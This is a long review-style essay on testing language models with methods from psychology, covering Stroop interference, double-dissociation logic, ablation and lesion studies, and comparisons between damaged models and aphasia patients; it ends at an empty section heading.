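EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test* reports that accuracy on mismatched words dropped to nearly zero in lists that mixed them with matching words. A smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025 found only slight improvements. Newer models have since replaced all five tested models.

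Patel and colleagues conclude that these models lack executive control, the ability to hold back a dominant response in favour of the one the task requires. But the models may instead have trouble with any long list in an image, for example because they lose their place or can't make out the colours.

The control conditions are evidence against this rival explanation. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that the models read the same words almost perfectly, so they could follow a long list. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, the models also named every colour correctly when the researchers replaced each word with a string of Xs of the same length, so they could see the colours. Lists in which each word matches its colour are less useful as a control, because a model can get those right by reading the words.

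The near-zero score on mixed lists is also well below chance. A model that had lost its place in the list would name another word's ink, and with few colours it would sometimes be right by luck. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words. Mixed lists may encourage this because reading gives the right answer for some items.

Other open models also seem better at storing lists than at ignoring distractions. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that six of them could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while a typical person can repeat about seven. The same models did worse than people at sorting cards by a rule that changed without warning. But most of these tasks used text, and copying digits is easier than matching colours to words in a picture.

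One result fits the dominant-response account less well. Patel (suketupatel.bsky.social, 2025) reported early results on Bluesky in which the models named only 75% of the colours correctly when the words were neutral office terms, compared with 57% to 75% for mismatched colour words. An office term doesn't suggest a rival colour, yet it seems to have reduced accuracy almost as much for one of the models. The models may tend to read the word instead of naming its colour, whatever the word is. Or meaningful words may give a model more to keep apart, as when Wang and Sun lengthened the values in their streams of updates and accuracy fell towards zero. The wrong answers could distinguish these explanations, because a model that reads the word would say "stapler", while one that mixes up items would name the ink colour of a different word.

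It is also unclear why length matters so much. If a model had the same small chance of misreading each word, its average accuracy would be the same for five words as for 40. Suppose instead that it names colours until it lapses into reading, and then reads to the end of the list. If it has probability $q$ of staying on task at each word, its average accuracy over $n$ mismatched words is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q^{\,i}$$

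With $q = 0.97$, this gives 91% for five words, which matches GPT-4o's score, but 85% for ten, 74% for 20 and 57% for 40. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much faster. A longer list must therefore make a lapse more likely at each word, or affect the model before it writes its first answer. Measuring accuracy at each position in the list would show which of these happens.

Patel and colleagues also attribute the failure to the transformer, the layered design with attention heads that nearly all language models share. Evidence from other models makes this doubtful. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models that accept images on Stroop-like tasks without long lists. On the simpler tasks, average accuracy fell from 85% when the cues agreed to 57% when they conflicted. But the larger models did about equally well in both conditions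 on the standard Stroop and a similar task with arrows, although nobody had built a control mechanism into them. On harder versions with two conflicts, even the larger models scored below chance.

*CogBattery* (2026) found a similar effect of model size in a text version of the task. Models answered with the word itself on 38% of mismatched trials, compared with 4% for people, and these answers made up more than four-fifths of the models' errors. Models with at least 27 billion parameters exceeded the human rate by much less. Neither study tested lists of 40 words, so models could still have a limit that appears only at that length. Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, though Patel regards that as practice at one task, not general control. According to TechRadar, GPT-5 can solve the task perfectly by writing and running a program, which avoids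 the conflict.

### Following the conflict inside a model

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built a version of the Stroop task from definitions and then intervened inside the models. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and the model has to give a word related to "doctor". The glossary calls for "forest", while the ordinary meaning suggests "hospital". The control prompt defines a neutral word, such as "class", as "forest" and asks about that instead. If $t$ is the word the glossary calls for and $d$ is the familiar one, the interference is

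$$\Delta = \big[\log P(t) - \log P(d)\big]_{\text{neutral}} - \big[\log P(t) - \log P(d)\big]_{\text{conflict}}$$

For a small Gemma 2 model, the bracket was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor". The model therefore gave "forest" about 19 million times the probability of "hospital" in the neutral prompt, but only about 3,000 times in the conflict prompt. It would almost always have answered correctly in both. A model can therefore pass a conflict item even when a shortcut influences its answer, and counting errors would not reveal that influence. Average interference was positive in all 11 models.

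Wang used prompts that gave a word its opposite meaning, such as "small means big", to find where the conflict acts. In five models with one to two billion parameters, Wang copied internal states from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the question. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost advantage. Much of this recovery is unsurprising, because two of the three words differ between the prompts, and replacing their states in an early layer is close to replacing the words.

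The state at the new meaning ("big" in this example) is more informative because that word is the same in both prompts. When Wang took this state from an unrelated item and left the other two copied states in place, recovery fell for every item tested. The familiar answer's score still dropped, but the required answer's score fell much further than when all three states came from the matching item.

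These models therefore had to preserve the new meaning as well as suppress the familiar response. If the same is true of the colour task, a model might fail because it represents the ink colour weakly, even if it suppresses the word as well as a person does. Wang's experiment can't settle this, because it used small text-only models and only items that had already shown interference. A comparable test would copy the internal states for each item's ink colour from a list of Xs into a list of mismatched colour words, and check whether the model went back to naming the ink colours.

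## What separate breakdowns after damage prove

A conflict item is an input chosen to expose a hidden mechanism. Researchers can also keep the inputs the same, damage the system, and see which abilities fail together and which separately. But separate failures can have several explanations, and psychologists have argued about these since the 1950s.

### Two patients and two components

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Davies's *Double Dissociation* explains that Teuber was studying people who could tell things apart by touch but not by sight after damage to the brain's temporal lobes. To check that sight was not just more fragile than touch, Teuber asked for a second patient with the reverse pattern and damage elsewhere in the brain.

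Psychologists later dropped the requirement that the two patients have damage in different places, because they wanted to learn about components of the mind rather than areas of the brain. Their inference relies on three assumptions, the last two of which Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986:

- The mind has components that work somewhat independently.
- Damage only subtracts. It can weaken or remove a component but can't add one, and the rest work as before.
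- All healthy people have the same components, so different patients provide evidence about the same system.

A single dissociation can be strong evidence against a theory that rules it out. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. After brain surgery, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories, which fitted the theory. After a head injury, another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally, which the theory implied could not happen. Psychologists turned to models with another route into long-term memory mainly because of KF's case.

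### Opposite profiles from one resource

Opposite profiles can also come from a single component. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same resource $r$, which is 1 in a healthy person and falls with damage, and that accuracy on them is

$$A_1 = 0.3 + 0.4r, \qquad A_2 = r^2$$

| Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (healthy) | 70% | 100% |
| 0.9 (mild damage) | 66% | 81% |
| 0.4 (severe damage) | 46% | 16% |

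The mildly damaged patient does better on task 2, and the severely damaged one does better on task 1. Psychologists call this a resource artefact.

Comparing the patients with a healthy person reveals the artefact in this example. The first patient keeps 94% of the healthy score on task 1 and 81% on task 2, and the second keeps 66% and 16%, so both have lost more on task 2. But this check doesn't always work. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice described a case in which performance on one task changes little with moderate damage and then drops sharply, while performance on the other declines steadily. Mild damage then impairs performance more on the second task, and severe damage impairs it more on the first, even relative to healthy scores.

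Comparing the patients with each other is safer. In the table, the mildly damaged patient is better at both tasks. Shallice asked for a crossover, in which patient A beats patient B on one task and B beats A on the other. A single resource can't produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers a score. A's better score on the first task would mean that A had more of the resource left, so A could not do worse on the second.

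*Beyond Existence*, by Kadlec and van Rooij, works out which theories remain possible under different assumptions of this kind. Even assuming that more of each process always improves performance, a crossover rules out a single process but not two processes that both tasks use.

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, supposes that naming any shape requires two modules. The first handles rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second does the opposite. Slight damage to the first module leaves a person unable to name ovals, and slight damage to the second leaves a person unable to name rectangles. These deficits form a perfect crossover, although neither module is specific to one shape.

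Two tasks can also break down separately when they share almost all of their machinery. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Dissociations can also arise when there is more than one way to do a task. A healthy right-handed person stands and uses the right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. If that hand is injured, the person can still pick fruit with the left but can't write on the blackboard. If the legs are injured instead, the person can write from a chair but can't pick fruit.

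### Lesions in artificial networks

From the 1980s, psychologists could test these possibilities by damaging artificial networks whose structure they knew. In 1991, Hinton and Shallice did this with a network they had trained to turn a word's letters into its meaning. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) explains that patients with deep dyslexia make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals", as well as errors of meaning. Diagrams of separate components did not explain why the two kinds of error occur together.

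Hinton and Shallice's damaged network made both kinds of error, along with mixed ones like reading SHIRT as "skirt". Its meaning units repeatedly adjusted one another until they settled into a pattern the network had learned for a word. When damage disturbed this process, the network could settle into the pattern for another word similar in meaning, spelling or both. A single lesion could therefore cause several symptoms that might seem to need separate explanations.

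Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a related network to study two patients with opposite reading difficulties. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The network learned 40 words, using one set of connections to produce a first approximation of each word's meaning from its letters and another set, the clean-up connections, to refine it. Removing 20% of the first set mainly impaired abstract words, while removing 70% of the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words.

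Every word used both sets of connections. But concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so the clean-up connections could help them more, while abstract words relied more on the first approximation. Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is partly about terminology, since someone could reasonably call the two sets of connections modules. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, report the same kind of result in a simpler network with less room for such a division of labour.

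Bullinaria and Chater had warned in 1995 that many double dissociations in networks occur only because the networks are small. An output unit adds up contributions $c_j$ from the hidden units, the units between input and output. The share that comes from unit $j$ is

$$C_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}$$

A unit's contribution to the output can be positive or negative, so a single contribution can be larger than the total. Removing that unit then reverses the output, and the unit behaves like a module for the words that depend on it. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 hidden units but very few in one with 100. In larger networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones.

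Language models are much larger, but their size does not guarantee that they spread computation evenly across their units. Lakretz and colleagues' recurrent network, for instance, relied on two units for long-distance agreement.

Frequency can also reverse the usual pattern. In 1993, Marchman trained a network on English past tenses and found that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones. Some of the irregular verbs had appeared in training up to 15 times as often as the regular ones, and Bullinaria argues that this frequency, rather than irregularity, protected them. When Bullinaria carefully balanced frequency against regularity, making irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, a single distributed network produced a true crossover. The crossover appeared only with particular amounts of two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections.

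Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network in which no single unit mattered much. It drew curves by repeatedly calculating

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n (1 - x_{n-1})$$

The curve is a spiral if $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Suppose the network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens the feedback by 5% lowers 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network can draw only spirals. Damage that strengthens it by 5% raises 1.95 to about 2.05, so the network can draw only loops. Ganis and Chater designed this network by hand and put both settings close to the threshold, so their example shows that such a case is possible but not that it is common.

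In a third example, the damage came before learning. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network that learned every past tense correctly when intact. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. When they instead hid the regular ending 60% of the time, as hearing loss might, it learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions. The second problem was in the network's input, and neither result required separate systems for the two kinds of verb.

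### Chance, and what the evidence is worth

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that double dissociations can arise by chance. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Performance varied along a rough bell curve even though the damage was equally severe each time. Some of the damaged networks did well on regular verbs and badly on irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. A neurologist who sees many patients and publishes the most striking cases could find similar extremes.

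A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow shows how rare these extremes can be. They damaged a similar network 13,720 times, removing 1% of the connections each time. By their strictest definition, a damaged network had to keep at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50% on the other. In 126 cases the regular verbs survived and the irregular ones did not, but the reverse happened only once. The chance that two randomly chosen damaged networks would form a double dissociation is therefore

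$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

A search through 1,000 of these networks would have about a 7% chance of finding such a pair, though this estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single reverse case. How the researchers found their cases therefore matters a great deal. The frequencies of the two patterns are also informative, because we would not expect a network with a separate route for each kind of verb to lose one of them 126 times as often as the other.

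Davies argues that psychologists can still use double dissociations despite this, because they never needed them to be proof. Double dissociations are evidence like any other, and the networks matter because they provide real rival explanations. The location of the damage also matters. If damage at one site repeatedly causes one profile and damage at another site causes the reverse, chance becomes a poor explanation, though Plaut's explanation still works.

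Glymour asked the more basic question of whether an unlimited supply of patients could identify the right architecture. Suppose a person can say or write any word they hear or read, which makes four abilities. If each ability has its own pathway, damage can remove any one of them alone. If all four pass through a single hub, no damage to the hub or its links can remove just one. Cutting the link from hearing to the hub removes two abilities, as does cutting the link from the hub to speech, and destroying the hub removes all four. So a single patient who could no longer write down heard words but kept the other three abilities would rule out the hub.

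This reasoning assumes that damage destroys a component completely. If damage can be partial, and writing down heard words needs more from the hub than the other abilities do, slight damage to the hub could remove only that ability. The same patient would then fit both architectures. Glymour concluded that even simple cases like this are hopeless without strong prior knowledge of how much each ability needs from each component.

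### Two ways for a language model to copy

Researchers who damage a language model can at least remove whole components. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* after noticing a parallel with the two-route account of reading. A person can copy "windowpane" letter by letter or by recognising the word, and the researchers suspected that language models similarly copy text either token by token or a whole word at a time.

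Researchers already knew of attention heads that copy single tokens. These are called induction heads. When a token appears for the second time, they look back to whatever followed it the first time and make that token more likely. Translation needs something else, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues used this procedure:

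1. They wrote a prompt with random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which has the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the random tokens appear again, followed by "w", so the model should continue with "ax".
2. They made a second version with different text before the line break, which left no "waxwing" to copy.
3. They took one head's output from the first version at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in the second version.
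4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

If $c_2$ is the second token of the word or name $c$, the head's concept-copying score is the average increase over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of 1,024 names:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big[\, P(c_2 \mid \text{output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{no change}) \,\big]$$

The researchers inserted a head's output two tokens before "ax". A head that makes "ax" more likely that early is probably carrying the whole word. To find token-copying heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

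The two scores picked out mostly different heads. The token heads attended to the next token to be copied, and the concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather a word's meaning. But the individual effects were tiny. In Llama 2 7B, the top concept head raised the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points, and the next best had about a tenth of that effect. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but removing many heads together gives stronger evidence.

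Feucht and colleagues gave each model a list of ten words, followed by the start of a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and tested whether it could supply the tenth item. They then ablated the highest-ranked heads of one kind. The results for Llama 2 7B show a crossover:

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
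| Copying nonsense | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The last row supports the two-route account. English words have both a spelling and a meaning, so either route should be enough to copy them.

When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked Llama 2 to copy a sentence, it paraphrased. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved or dropped other phrases. Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote different code that did the same thing. These errors resemble G.R.'s reading of CANARY as "parrot" because they preserve the meaning but not the form.

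The paraphrases are less systematic evidence than the accuracy scores. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that made the model paraphrase without completely stopping it from copying. Llama 3 was also the only one of the four models to rewrite the code correctly.

### How well the two routes withstand the objections

The crossover rules out the possibility that the tasks depend only on a single resource of which more is always better. It is also unlikely to be an extreme result that arose by chance, because the researchers ranked the heads with a separate test instead of searching thousands of random lesions for the most striking pair, and then used 1,024 prompts for each task.

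However, half of the result is close to circular. The token heads were chosen because they help to copy random tokens, so it is unsurprising that the model failed to copy nonsense without them. The failures in translation and antonyms after removing the concept heads are more informative, because those heads were chosen for their effect on English names, and nothing in that test required them to matter for the other two tasks.

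Chater's objection applies in full. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, and both kinds of copying rely on the same embeddings and feed-forward networks. So the experiment supports two specialised sets of heads within a largely shared system. The sets are also not fully separate, since some heads seem to copy the next item whether it is a token or a word, and the dissociation was weaker for single-token words.

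The results were less clear in the other two models. In OLMo 2 7B, ablating concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on far less text than the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may still have been partly fused. Caramazza's third assumption, that all healthy systems have the same components, therefore seems doubtful for language models.

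Another experiment by Feucht and colleagues gives stronger evidence about what the concept heads carry. They recorded these heads' outputs while Llama 2 translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they transferred the outputs of function vector heads, which earlier researchers had found to carry information about the task, the meaning stayed the same and the language changed. A general loss of some resource could not explain why each transfer predictably changed one part of the answer.

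### Reciting and reasoning

In 2025, Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to separate memorisation from reasoning by editing a model's weights. They measured how sharply the model's average error rises when its weights change in a given direction. The error rises steeply if many inputs depend on that direction, but only slightly if the direction stores a single memorised passage, since few other inputs use it. When they removed the directions that had little effect on average error, the model recited much less of its training text, while its logical reasoning stayed largely intact.

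This dissociation runs in only one direction, so task difficulty could explain part of it. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time will recite a 50-token passage perfectly only about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$), but it may still do well on reasoning questions with one-word answers.

A comparison between two kinds of factual question is more convincing. The edited models became worse at recalling facts from memory but could still find facts in a text they were given. The answers are similarly short in both cases, so length can't explain the difference. Arithmetic also got worse, which suggests that it depends on narrowly used weights like those that store facts. This is more consistent with the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described than with a general method of calculation.

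### How ablation can mislead

Removing part of a model may put the rest into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a head always produces some output, setting that output to zero can disrupt later layers that are adapted to receiving it, even if they don't use the information in it. Feucht and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average over 1,024 ordinary documents.

Replacing a head's output with its average can also put the model in an unnatural state. If a head represents digits as points on a circle, the average of many digits is near the centre, where no digit belongs. A failure after ablation could then come from this unnatural state rather than the missing information. In Llama 2, general disruption is a poor explanation because each ablation impaired one kind of copying and left the other intact.

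Later parts of a model can also compensate for the damage. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found several heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Removing all these heads reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only about 5%, because other heads, which had contributed little before, took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between layers in a larger model and named it the Hydra effect.

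Compensation violates Caramazza's assumption that undamaged components work as before. A component can therefore be important in normal use even if removing it changes almost nothing. For example, Llama 2 could still translate without its token heads, but those heads may contribute to translation when present. Compensation can also create a false dissociation if one task has a backup and the other does not, as with the person who picks fruit left-handed. Researchers can check for compensation by recording what the remaining heads do before and after the ablation.

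In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the lesion method to a machine that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference and almost as many were necessary for all three games, but some were necessary for only one.

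The transistors that Jonas and Kording removed carry out basic operations such as adding binary numbers, and Donkey Kong and Space Invaders use those operations differently. Removing one transistor could therefore stop only Donkey Kong, and removing another could stop only Space Invaders. This would be a double dissociation, and by the usual reasoning each transistor might seem to be a component for one game. The lesions were precise and the results were repeatable, but the games did not match the functions of the parts.

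Translation and nonsense copying are also categories that researchers chose, and they may match a model's components no better than video games match transistors. One way to test the match is to copy a component's state into another context and see what carries over. Copying the outputs of Llama's concept heads into another prompt carried over the word "child", but nothing of Donkey Kong would carry over if the state of a supposed Donkey Kong transistor were copied into another game.

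## Damaged models compared with people who have aphasia

The paraphrases that Llama 2 wrote without its token heads resembled G.R.'s reading errors, but single resemblances like this are easy to find among thousands of outputs. In 2026, several groups looked for resemblances more systematically by damaging language models and giving them tests that clinicians use for aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage. Most concluded that damaged models fail in some of the same ways as patients, but one found that the differences were much larger than the similarities.

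The studies compare models with patients at three levels of detail:

- A diagnosis is a label for a broad type of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.
- A symptom profile records how often each kind of error occurs.
- An item-by-item comparison checks whether each kind of error occurs on the same questions.

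Matching a diagnosis is the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism, because people with very different symptoms can have the same diagnosis. Matching a profile, meaning the number of errors of each type, is stronger evidence. But if a patient and a model each make ten errors of meaning in naming 175 pictures, their counts agree even if the patient misnames animals and the model misnames tools. Matching the errors on individual pictures is stronger still, because a different mechanism that matches the counts by chance is unlikely to also match which pictures are misnamed.

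### Matching a diagnosis

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them. To find the parts linked to each type of aphasia, the researchers trained the models on transcripts of patients' speech and gave each part $u$ the score

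$$\text{Score}(u) = \sum_{\theta \in u} \sum_{s} \big| g_\theta^{(s)}\, \theta^{(s)} \big|$$

where $\theta$ is a weight in that part and $g_\theta^{(s)}$ measures how strongly the model's error at training step $s$ depends on it. They then overwrote up to 2% of the parts with random weights, starting with the highest scores.

The researchers tested the damaged models on the written items of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored out of 100. Scores fell as the damage increased, and fell further than when the researchers damaged the same number of parts at random. But the total score measures how severe an aphasia is and does little to identify its type. Damage aimed at either type lowered it, as did random damage. In OLMo, the two types of targeted damage led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster, which shows only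 that it did more harm.

To show that the models had different types of aphasia, Wang and colleagues would need something like the crossover that Shallice asked for, with one model better at comprehension and the other at producing fluent speech. The battery has separate sections for these abilities, but they report only the total. The diagnosis of aphasia also means little here, because losing about one point would be enough for a model to receive it. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia.

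The evidence about aphasia type comes mainly from answers to one question, "How are you today?" With damage aimed at Broca's aphasia, OLMoE answered just "Yes". With damage aimed at Wernicke's, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." Wang and colleagues also had a classifier sort outputs into the two types, and it was right 80% to 95% of the time, but the outputs came from models they had trained to imitate patients and had not yet damaged.

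The targeted damage may have done more harm simply because weights that matter for predicting patients' speech probably matter for predicting any English text. The researchers could test this by scoring the weights on healthy people's speech instead and damaging the highest-scoring ones. If the models did just as badly, the method would have found weights that are important for language in general.

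### Matching a patient's profile

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (July 2026), Yang, Guan and colleagues compared damaged models with 278 individual patients. They used LLaVA 1.6, which accepts images, and the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which a person names 175 pictures. They damaged one layer at a time by adding noise to a share of its weights. Each selected weight $w$ became $w(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with mean zero. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share of weights and noise level, each with 50 random draws.

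The researchers sorted responses into seven categories, including correct answers and failures to respond. They counted a category as matched if the patient's and model's totals differed by no more than a tolerance based on how much people's scores change between two sittings. For 97.8% of patients, at least one damaged model matched in six or more categories.

This figure depends heavily on the search, because each patient could be paired with the best of 200,000 damaged models. When the researchers kept each patient's best combination but used its median result over the 50 random draws, the share fell to 55.8%. When they drew five combinations at random, at least one matched 34.9% of patients on average. They then mixed the counts from different damaged models, so that each category kept its usual range but the counts were combined arbitrarily. At least one of five such artificial profiles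 matched 25.8% of patients. The way the model's errors occur together therefore accounts for an advantage of about nine percentage points. There was no advantage when a match required only five categories.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used the same model and brought in brain scans. They first fitted a formula to patients' data that predicts damage to 24 brain regions from the mix of errors a person makes. Then, for each damaged version of LLaVA, they did the following:

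1. They put the model's error profile into the formula, which gave a predicted brain lesion.
2. They found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and averaged their actual lesions.
3. They compared the prediction with this average, and with averages for five patients chosen at random.

On picture naming, the prediction was closer to the lesions of the similar patients in 1,333 of 1,987 cases (67%), compared with about half expected by chance. On a sentence-completion task, it was closer in 68% of cases. The gains were small. On naming, choosing similar patients raised the correlation by a mean of 0.013 and a median of 0.073.

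A more serious problem is that the test would probably give a similar result for error profiles that didn't come from a language model. The researchers had fitted the formula to these same patients, so it should predict roughly the lesions of patients with a given mix of errors, wherever that mix came from. Running the test on invented error counts that resemble a patient's would show how much the model contributes.

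Fridriksson and colleagues also found that the formula predicted lesions in brain regions associated with meaning for models that made mostly meaning errors, and in regions associated with sound for models that made mostly sound errors. This finding has the same weakness, because the formula had already learned those associations from the patients.

### The Text Aphasia Battery

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, looked at the full range of damage instead of the best matches. They used five models with about one billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer of these models has seven large grids of weights, four for attention and three for the feed-forward network. The researchers damaged one grid $W$ at a time:

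$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Each entry of $M$ is 0 with probability $s$ and 1 otherwise, so the rule sets a random share $s$ of the weights to zero. They set $s$ to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

Each damaged model answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test adapted for systems that can only read and write. The tasks include describing a trip, repeating "catastrophe", saying whether people cut grass with an axe, and picking an object from a list. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, invented words, missing grammatical words and endless repetition. One damaged model wrote "the" over and over, and another called the object used for cutting a "kneec".

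From 112,426 outputs, the researchers calculated how often each symptom occurred after each kind of damage. If $a_j$ and $f_j$ are the rates of symptom $j$ after attention and feed-forward damage to the same layers at the same severity, the distance between the two profiles is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{21} (f_j - a_j)^2} = 3.73 \text{ percentage points}$$

A difference of about 0.8 points on every symptom would give this distance. It is about as large as the change from one level of severity to the next. When the researchers set a whole grid to zero, the distance rose to 8.05 points. The largest difference was in unclear meaning, which was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage.

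This is good evidence of a small average difference, since the difference remained when the researchers compared outputs of similar length or with a similar number of symptoms. But it is of little use for identifying how any one model was damaged. A classifier given a single profile from an unfamiliar model identified the kind of damage correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

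The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damage. Grammatical symptoms were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and symptoms of meaning after damage to the first half of the model. Symptoms of sound and fluency were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model, and damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that later layers handle the details of the wording because they are nearer the output. The evidence for the sound symptoms is weak, because each appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs on average and the researchers rescaled every symptom to its own maximum before comparing depths.

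### How different are the symptoms?

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 speech samples in the same way, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia. Signs of trouble finding words appeared in 22% of the human samples and 0.3% of the models' outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 11% of the human samples and 43% of the models' outputs. People's symptoms also tended to occur together, and 50 of 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model samples.

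The researchers concluded that human aphasia depends on how the brain is organised and is not just what happens when any language system breaks down. Some of their data weakens this argument. The table shows the average percentage of samples with each symptom in a group, for people telling stories and models writing continuous text.

| Symptoms | People | Damaged models | Undamaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
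| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sound | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, going off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The damaged and undamaged models show nearly the same "symptoms". Most of these are therefore ordinary in small models, which tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the most likely next token, as they did here. The damaged column also averages severe lesions with many that had almost no effect. A fairer comparison would use only models whose impairment was about as severe as the patients'.

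The rates of individual symptoms also depend heavily on which model scores the outputs. When Roll and colleagues had a Gemma model rescore some of them, its scores, like Gemini's, showed that attention and feed-forward damage had different effects, but the two sets of scores disagreed about which symptoms differed and in which direction. A Qwen model's scores agreed with Gemini's barely more than expected by chance. Still, the broad contrast with people is too large to dismiss because of these disagreements.

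The effects also depend on the size of the model. Damaging a single layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has seven billion parameters, produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Removing 25% of one feed-forward grid in these layers caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for one of the attention grids. The larger model may compensate better for damage to a single layer.

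These studies disagree partly because they chose the damage in different ways:

| Study | Damage it reports on | Comparison with patients | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Parts linked to patients' speech | Diagnosis and overall severity | Alike |
| Yang and colleagues, July | The best match for each patient | Profile of naming errors | Mostly alike |
| Fridriksson and colleagues | All but the most extreme cases | Brain lesions predicted from the profile | Alike more often than chance |
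| Roll and colleagues | All damage, averaged | Profile of symptoms in text | Mostly different |

The results of Yang's and Roll's groups are compatible, because some damaged models can resemble a patient even if most do not. Roll and colleagues also found some resemblances. Damage to one attention grid, the keys, gave a profile with a similarity of 0.81 to that of people with anomic aphasia, who mainly have trouble finding words. This was the only match between a type of aphasia and a type of damage that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the same damage also had a similarity of 0.70 to healthy people, so the resemblance is not specific to aphasia, which a comparison with patients alone would not have shown.

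### Predicting errors from a missing stage

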